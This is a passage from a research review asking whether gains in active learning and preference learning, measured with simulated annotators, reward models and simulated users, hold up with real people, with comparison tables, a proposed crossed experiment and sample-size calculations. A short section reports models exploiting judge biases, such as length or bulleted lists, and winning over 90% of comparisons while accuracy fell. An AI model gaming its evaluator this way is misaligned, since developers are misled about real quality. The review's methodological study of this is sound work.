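Asghari and colleagues' annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It worked much like B-Pref's stochastic teacher, making each choice with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. The same reward model then scored the results. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the reward model is much larger than the model it taught, its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. They didn't test this with human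 labellers. One reason to doubt it is that Mu and colleagues' analysis suggests that Asghari and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs favours close calls, on which people are less reliable.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from choosing pairs by rule instead of at random. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Their rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the widest predicted gap in quality. They tried several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as annotators, and the rule had no consistent advantage over random sampling in win rate. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

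The selection rule did help in one case where training was unstable. When a small Gemma model learned to avoid harmful answers, some runs with randomly chosen pairs badly damaged its general abilities, and choosing pairs with the rule largely prevented this.

### Large gaps and close calls

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection rules on answers from 30 language models, using a language model as the annotator. They then trained a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the resulting labels. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points. The middle columns are for the DPO model, and the first of them is an average over three tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.

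| Pairs chosen | Three tests | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.6 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be good (DTS) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 22.4 |
| Large gap in quality (DRTS) | 8.3 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| Large gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 6.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small model, with no labels (DeltaQwen) | 7.7 | 31.6 | 10.0 |

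Melikidze and colleagues' two large-gap rules did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The saving was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original data set. For DPO, asking about the most uncertain pairs was worse than selecting pairs at random.

Large gaps may have helped here and not in Oh and colleagues' experiments because the answers here came from thirty models of different sizes, which produce some very good and some very bad answers. Oh and colleagues drew all the answers to a prompt from the one model they were training, so even the widest gap may have been small.

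Rules that select pairs with a large gap between the answers are more likely to work with people than rules that select close pairs, because people can answer the queries more easily. But the saving in feedback may have little to do with the annotator. DeltaQwen uses no annotator and treats a large model's answer as better than a small one's, yet it had the best average on the DPO tests. DPO can learn from the contrast between two answers even when the label is predictable. Reward models seem to need more varied comparisons, and DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection when used to train them.

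Researchers disagree on how large the gap between the two items in a pair should be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties as the most informative pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favour moderate differences.

### What is known with human labels

Melikidze and colleagues didn't repeat their comparison with people either. *ActiveDPO* (2025) describes its aim as saving human annotations, but a reward model trained on human labels annotated the new answers, and a reward model scored the results. *AERO* (November 2026) labels a pair itself when its reward models agree and asks an oracle when they disagree. It measures its saving in oracle queries. If a person replaced the oracle, that person would get only the pairs on which the reward models disagree.

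*RLTHF* (2025) comes closer to a human test. GPT-4o labels most of the data, and people label the items it most likely got wrong. On a data set of conversations, human labels for 6% of the items raised the accuracy of the preference labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. *RLTHF* also tested the same number of human labels on random items, which is the right baseline. But a language model trained on the labels might improve by more or less than their accuracy did.

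A small amount of human feedback can also be enough to personalise a system that has first been trained on simulated data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a system learned from synthetic data how preferences can vary, then adapted to 28 volunteers using 15 comparisons from each. The volunteers preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. This result shows an advantage over no personalisation, but not whether choosing queries carefully would work better than choosing them at random.

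The savings claimed for choosing which pairs to label have been measured almost entirely with language models as annotators. They may not hold up with people, since active queries lost their advantage over random ones in Zhou and Biyik's crowd-sourced test.

### When one model labels and scores

In most of these experiments, the language model that supplies the labels, or a closely related model, also evaluates the result. A control benchmark also uses one reward function for both labeling and evaluation, but that function defines the goal. A language model only approximates human judgment, so a method can score well by learning the model's quirks.

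Suppose a new method leads its baseline by 8 points when the same model labels the training data and judges the results. Of those points, 5 come from answers that are better by people's standards, and 3 come from the method having learned more of the model's biases, such as a bias toward bulleted lists. If people did both the labelling and the judging, and the method learned equally well from them, the lead would be 5 points, for a retained gain of 0.63. A bias that helped both methods equally would not change the lead. But a method that learns more from each label will also learn biases faster, so the error tends to favour the more efficient method.

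Oh and colleagues found that when a weak reward model supplied both the labels and the scores, some language models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over ten points.

Using two different models helps only if they aren't closely related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judge models favour models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the training text itself, 8.9% when the writer and the judge belonged to the same series within a model family, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series of the same family.

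An independent test can show how much of a gain depends on a language-model judge. In the DPO tests of Melikidze and colleagues' large-gap rules, 56% to 68% of the lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses such a judge to pick the better answer. The rest came from the other three tests, so the lead did not depend entirely on a judge's preferences.

People and models can also share a bias. In *AlpacaFarm*, both preferred longer answers, and training on preferences from either made answers longer. A method that scores better with simulated annotators because its answers are longer would also score better with human judges, although its answers might be no more useful.

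### Models that play the user

To train an assistant for conversations, researchers often prompt a language model to play a user with a particular goal, and another model scores the conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how well the resulting gains hold up. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same.

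One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to role-play, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real conversations with chatbots. In a study with 283 people, each participant wrote a text with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
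| Score with role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Win rate with people against starting assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the starting one. The role-player's scores also didn't distinguish between the two trained assistants, although people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user 57.3% of the time.

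Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant on simulated users that it didn't train with. This would have shown which of the two trained assistants was better. It would still have exaggerated the gain from training with the role-player, because the assistant trained that way scored 12 points above the starting assistant even with the fine-tuned user.

A role-playing model can nonetheless produce gains that people notice. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used one to train an assistant to consider how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation. In simulation, this training improved task performance by 18.5% and interactivity, as rated by a model, by 46.3% over the better of two baselines. In a study with 201 people, the assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The advantage held up, but the measures differ too much to calculate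 how much of the gain was retained.

Suh and colleagues followed the same general procedure as Wu and colleagues for their human study, so the different outcomes probably come from the training. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, a different simulated user and a reward that accounted for the next several turns. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with human users.

Wu and colleagues' two baselines seem to have switched rank between simulated users and real people. One was an ordinary model, and the other was the same model prompted to ask more questions. When helping simulated users edit documents, the prompted model produced 12% less text, which Wu and colleagues treat as a sign of efficiency. But real people took about 6% longer with it than with the ordinary model, judging by the reported time savings. Participants complained of repeated questions, which don't use up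 a simulated user's time or patience. The writing tasks weren't identical, and length isn't the same as time, but a developer who relied on the simulated result to save people time could have picked the wrong baseline.

### Agents that serve customers

Researchers also use simulated users to test agents that book flights or handle returns. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 such tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less.

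Raising every agent's success rate equally wouldn't change which agent is better. But cooperative users could hide the advantage of an agent that handles vague or impatient customers well. The human study used only one agent, so it can't show whether this happens.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the model that simulated the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated users could mistake the effect of changing the simulated user for an improvement in the agent.

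The error also varied with the task. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts by people in the United States on tasks it had never completed in five simulated runs, but in only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the first difference is probably luck, because the researchers used the same five runs to decide which tasks were hard. The second difference is harder to explain by luck. An agent that improves mainly on moderately hard tasks could therefore look better in simulation than it is with people.

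The match also varied with the user's dialect. Simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

More detailed simulated users can match human ratings more closely. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations between people and assistants about mathematics and writing. When simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. That is high enough to find large differences between assistants, but too low to tell which of two similar assistants is better.

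Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers would then report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same.

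## Which features of a benchmark predict whether a gain transfers

Developers can't rerun every simulated comparison with real people, so it would help to know from the benchmark alone which gains are likely to hold up. The table below lists methods tested with both simulated and human teachers. The last column gives the highest level each method reached with people. At level 1 the method works, at level 2 it beats its baseline, at level 3 its gain in labels is as large as in simulation, and at level 4 the gain holds when measured in time or money.

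"No baseline" marks cases in which people never taught the rival method. For example, *CAL-Log* (Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, 2026) simulated a method that weighs how informative a document is against how long it will take to label. The method took an average of 38 simulated minutes to reach an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 94 for random sampling. Forty-two people then tried the tool, but the paper reports only their opinions of it.

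| Study and method | Field | Simulated gain | Result with people | People | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Baum, constructed queries | Active learning | Very large, on other tasks | Worse than three baselines | – | 1 |
| Huijser and van Gemert, boundary marks | Active learning | 0.1 to 0.2 in area under the curve | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 | 2 on one task of three |
| Baldridge and Palmer, uncertainty sampling | Active learning | 4.55% fewer errors | Better with the expert, worse with the beginner | 2 | 2 with one person |
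| Chen and colleagues, CAUSE | Active learning | 0.027 in area under the curve | −0.029 and 0.011 | 2 | 2 with one person |
| Chen, cost-aware selection | Active learning | 33.3% less time | Up to 26.5% less time | – | 4 for the best user |
| Wei and colleagues, Cost-CAUSE | Active learning | Up to 5.6% more area under the curve | 20.5% to 30.2% less time | – | 4 |
| Jamieson and colleagues, similarity questions | Crowdsourcing | Clear lead | No lead | About 400 | 1 |
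| Zhou and Biyik, active queries | Preference learning | Lead for every method | No lead | A crowd | 1 |
| *Preference Transformer*, weighted model | Preference learning | 23.7 points in mazes, 0.5 in locomotion | 29.2 and 21.3 points | The researchers | 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, transformer model | Preference learning | Ahead in 4 of 9 comparisons | Ahead in 8 of 9 | About 100 | 2 |
| *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization*, DPPO | Preference learning | Lead over both baselines | Lead over both | The researchers | 3 against one baseline |
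| Bai and colleagues, STAR | Preference learning | 35% over MRN | 3% to 5% over DTR, on other tasks | Reused answers | 2 |
| Muslimani and Taylor, SDP | Preference learning | Score of 534 against 226 | Significantly better | 16 | 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, RIME | Preference learning | Ahead on five tasks of six | Significantly better | 5 | 2 |
| *MENTOR*, proposed goals | Preference learning | Faster than no feedback | Faster than no feedback | – | 2 |
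| Cederborg and colleagues, policy shaping | Interactive learning | 18 points over no teacher | 36 and 59 points | 26 | 3 |
| Yu and colleagues, adaptive use of advice | Interactive learning | Fastest in Pac-Man | Fastest in Pac-Man | 10 | 2 |
| *Newtonian Action Advice* | Interactive learning | More reward than policy shaping | More reward | – | 2 |
| *AlpacaFarm*, PPO | Language models | 10.1 points | 10.8 points | 16 | 3 |
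| *AlpacaFarm*, expert iteration | Language models | 5.2 points | 1.4 points | 16 | Unclear |
| Suh and colleagues, role-playing user | Language models | 20.0 points | Win rate of 50.6% | 283 in all | 1 |
| Suh and colleagues, fine-tuned user | Language models | 21.6 points | Win rate of 58.1% | 283 in all | 2 |
| Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM | Language models | 18.5% better task performance | 17.6% more satisfaction | 201 | 2 |
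| Christiano and colleagues, learning from comparisons | Preference learning | No rival method | Mostly half to fully as efficient as the oracle | Contractors | 1, no baseline |
| Ibarz and colleagues, expert recordings | Preference learning | Half the labelling time | Similar to the oracle in most games | Contractors | 1, no baseline |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, R4 | Preference learning | Tested against four rivals | Close to its simulated score | 8 | 1, no baseline |
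| Merk and colleagues, REC | Preference learning | Score of 382 against 239 | Learned the manoeuvre | 1 | 1, no baseline |
| Metcalf and colleagues, REED | Preference learning | Return of 0.66 against 0.21 | Fell behind the oracle late in training | 2,033 | 1, no baseline |
| *Rule Writing or Annotation*, committee selection | Active learning | Half the data | Beat hand-written rules | 7 | 1, no baseline |
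| Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, CAL-Log | Active learning | 2.4 times as fast as random sampling | Favourable opinions | 42 | None, no baseline |

A dash marks an unknown number. The table leaves out human experiments without a matching simulation, such as Google's Thai project, and studies that only timed people, such as MITRE's.

### Counting time

The clinical studies give the best support for counting time instead of labels. CAUSE, which was developed using word counts, helped only one of two nurses, while Cost-CAUSE, which accounts for annotation time, saved time on the same collection of hospital notes. But Cost-CAUSE also had a larger lead over random sampling in simulation, up to 5.6% compared with 3.3% for CAUSE according to Wei and colleagues, so it could lose more and still beat random sampling.

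Settles, Craven and Friedland's result goes the other way, because their cost-aware learner did worse than random sampling when it had to predict times.

A simulation can also count time unrealistically. CAL-Log predicts the time for a document as

time = α + β × log(1 + length)

where α covers the effort of switching to a new document and β reflects how fast the annotator reads. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya argue that people skim, so a 500-word document takes only about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one. To avoid testing the method on its own assumptions, they simulated an annotator who needs 3 seconds per document plus 0.24 seconds per word. This annotator takes about eight times as long over the longer document, which favours any method that avoids long ones. If real annotators skim as much as the researchers believe, the simulation exaggerates CAL-Log's lead.

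*A Survey on Cost Types* proposes a broader measure, the cost of annotation plus the cost of the trained classifier's mistakes. Under this measure, a method that saves ten hours of labelling isn't an improvement if it leads to extra mistakes that cost more than those ten hours.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Three of the clearest failures come from methods that choose or construct their own queries: Lang and Baum's blurred digits, the similarity questions and the active reward queries. The weighted reward model, DPPO and PPO all learned from randomly drawn pairs and kept most or all of at least one lead with real people.

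Cost-CAUSE and expert iteration are exceptions. Cost-CAUSE selects uncertain sentences and still saved time. Expert iteration used random pairs but may have lost most of its gain.

The labellers differed too. In several of the studies with random pairs, they were the researchers themselves or workers who had passed a screening test, who may make fewer mistakes than an ordinary crowd. Both methods also usually learned from the same answers, so an unusually careless labeller couldn't affect only one of them.

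Margatina and Aletras recommend that researchers analyse which examples each method selects and publish the selected data sets. Other researchers could then measure how quickly and accurately people label each set without rebuilding the system. This would show whether one method selects harder examples, but not how people's answers would change its later selections.

### Making the simulated mistakes realistic

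Two language-model studies suggest that fitting a simulator to people helps gains transfer. Suh and colleagues' assistant improved for real users only when it was trained with the simulated user fitted to real conversations. In *AlpacaFarm*, simulated annotators designed to vary as a group of people would ranked PPO and best-of-1024 in the same order as people did, but a simulated annotator using a single consistent prompt did not.

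However, tests with an error-free oracle were enough to identify the better method for SDP and for the weighted reward model in mazes. Invented errors made active selection look too good for the similarity questions and too bad in Totakura and colleagues' test on news articles.

The successful fitted simulators all come from language tasks, so the pattern may not extend to robotics. They also reproduced human behavior besides mistakes. Suh and colleagues' simulated user, for example, copied how people write.

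*A Survey on Cost Types* models an answer as a random draw whose probabilities can depend on the annotator, the query and the stage of the project. A fixed error rate leaves out all three. Developers could start with a small pilot in which several people answer the same easy and hard queries, both early and late in a session.

### Allowing more than one good answer

In two studies of Pac-Man, human feedback was more useful than simulation suggested, because there were several good answers and the simulated teacher recognised only one winning strategy. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, people seem to have wanted different things, and active learning lost its advantage.

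Whether a gain transfers depends partly on whether each person accepts several good answers or different people insist on different ones. Adaptive selection can still work well when people disagree, as it did in the search for the funniest cartoon caption.

A gain can also fail to transfer when a task has a single right answer. Medical entities have fairly definite boundaries, but CAUSE still did worse than random sampling with one nurse. The comparison with Pac-Man is uneven, because policy shaping's baseline had no teacher. Policy shaping could be hurt by human mistakes and the baseline could not, which makes its large gain more impressive.

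### Tuning settings on simulated answers

No study in the table compares a method tuned on oracle labels with the same method under settings fixed beforehand. *AlpacaFarm* provides the closest evidence, finding that the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback. But SDP beat PEBBLE with human teachers even though Muslimani and Taylor had changed the network size after the main simulation.

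Margatina and Aletras worry that researchers tune models too little in active-learning experiments. These experiments involve so many models that researchers often give them all the same settings. A practitioner has only one model and can tune it, which might change which selection rule works best. Training also sometimes fails completely, and the model's uncertainty scores are then meaningless, so a rule that relies on them effectively picks at random.

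Choosing the method that scores best in a simulation also tends to overstate its gain. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of ranking clusters of sentences, kept the one with the best learning curve, and then tested the simulation's best overall method with the nurses. The highest of several noisy scores is usually due partly to luck, so some of that method's lead would probably disappear even in a second simulation. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the chosen method on new data before testing it with people.

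### Having people teach the baseline

Testing the baseline with people makes it possible to see when a gain fails to transfer, but doesn't make transfer more likely. The seven "no baseline" cases lack this test, so none of them could show a lost advantage.

Margatina and Aletras advise researchers to compare as many methods as possible and report how much results vary between runs. This is realistic in simulation but rarely with people. If the budget allows for only one baseline in the human study, it should be the competing method that performed best in simulation, tested on the same tasks.

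Of the other five features, the choice of questions shows the clearest pattern, followed by whether the simulation counts time. Neither pattern is secure, because six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways and only 23 rows of the table have a baseline.

### A crossed experiment

To separate the effect of the teacher from everything else, researchers could test two methods with two teachers:

1. **Fix the settings.** Before anyone answers a query, the researchers choose the networks, label budget, length of training and measure of success. They tune both methods equally, on a task that they won't use in the test.
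2. **Run the simulation.** The simulated teacher teaches each method about 50 times under these settings.
3. **Balance the order.** Each participant teaches both methods. A random half start with the new method and the rest with the baseline.
4. **Record the time.** The software times every answer, so the researchers can plot performance against both labels and seconds.

Balancing the order in which people use the methods matters because people improve with practice. In Chen and colleagues' study, people used CAUSE in the second week. If practice had added 0.02 to that week's score, it would have inflated CAUSE's result, and CAUSE's simulated lead was only 0.027. In a balanced design, practice helps each method equally often. Clancy and colleagues balanced the order when eight people corrected whole documents and separate sentences.

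They also warn that 35-minute sessions were too short to show the effects of stamina. All their participants preferred separate sentences, and many found them more interesting, but this might wear off over a working day.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people may favour the first or last option they see, so the software should randomise which clip appears on which side. They add that the previous item can change how someone judges the next one, which is a reason to shuffle queries within each batch. Many papers don't say who gave the feedback, although expertise and motivation can affect its quality. Paying by the hour would be sensible, since payment per answer could encourage people to rush and distort their response times.

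The quantity to measure is the change in the method's advantage:

transfer gap = (method − baseline, with people) − (method − baseline, with the simulated teacher)

A gap of 0 means the full advantage carried over, and a negative gap means it shrank. Unlike retained gain, the gap stays meaningful when the simulated advantage is close to zero. For the weighted reward model on locomotion, the retained gain is 43, which seems too large to be meaningful, while the gap is 20.8 points. For CAUSE, the gaps were −0.056 with the first nurse and −0.016 with the second, an average of −0.036.

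### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers want to repeat the test of CAUSE with enough nurses to measure the gap. Assume that:

- The simulated advantage is 0.027, and enough simulated runs have made its error negligible.
- The gap varies between nurses in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.028, the value calculated from the first two nurses.
- The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

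The number of people needed is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / change to detect)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting the loss of half the gain, or 0.0135, takes 34 people by this formula and 36 after a correction for small samples. The table shows the corrected numbers for other assumptions.

| Share of the gain that people lose | Standard deviation 0.014 | Standard deviation 0.028 | Standard deviation 0.056 |
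|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| Half | 11 | 36 | 137 |
| A quarter | 36 | 137 | 542 |

The standard deviation is the weakest assumption, because two nurses reveal very little about how much nurses vary. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

With only two participants, the estimate is very uncertain. CAUSE's average advantage with the nurses was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.25. As a retained gain, that interval runs from about −10 to 9.

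With sixteen people, the number in Muslimani and Taylor's study, the interval would narrow to about 0.55 on either side of the measured fraction of the gain retained. A measured fraction of 0.5 would then be consistent with losing the whole gain or keeping all of it. Sixteen people can be enough to show that one method beats another, as SDP beat PEBBLE, but measuring how much of the advantage remains usually takes more people.

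Chen and colleagues' schedule took each nurse about 13 hours, including training, practice and breaks, so 36 nurses would need roughly 460 hours. Assigning different people to each method would shorten each person's work but require many more people, four times as many in total if a person's scores with the two methods have a correlation of 0.5.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind measures the gap for only one pair of methods on one task. To find out which features predict the gap, researchers need to vary the benchmarks as well as the people. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya calculated that they would need at least 15 data sets to confirm a lead of 0.77 standard deviations for CAL-Log over BADGE, a rival selection rule. They had six on which the methods reached the target score. By the same reasoning, researchers would need about 28 benchmarks with a feature and 28 without it to detect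 an equally large difference between the two groups.

Changing one feature within a single experiment would take much less work. For example, the same nurses could teach CAUSE with and without time estimates, using the same notes and software. Any consistent difference between the two gaps would then come from accounting for time.
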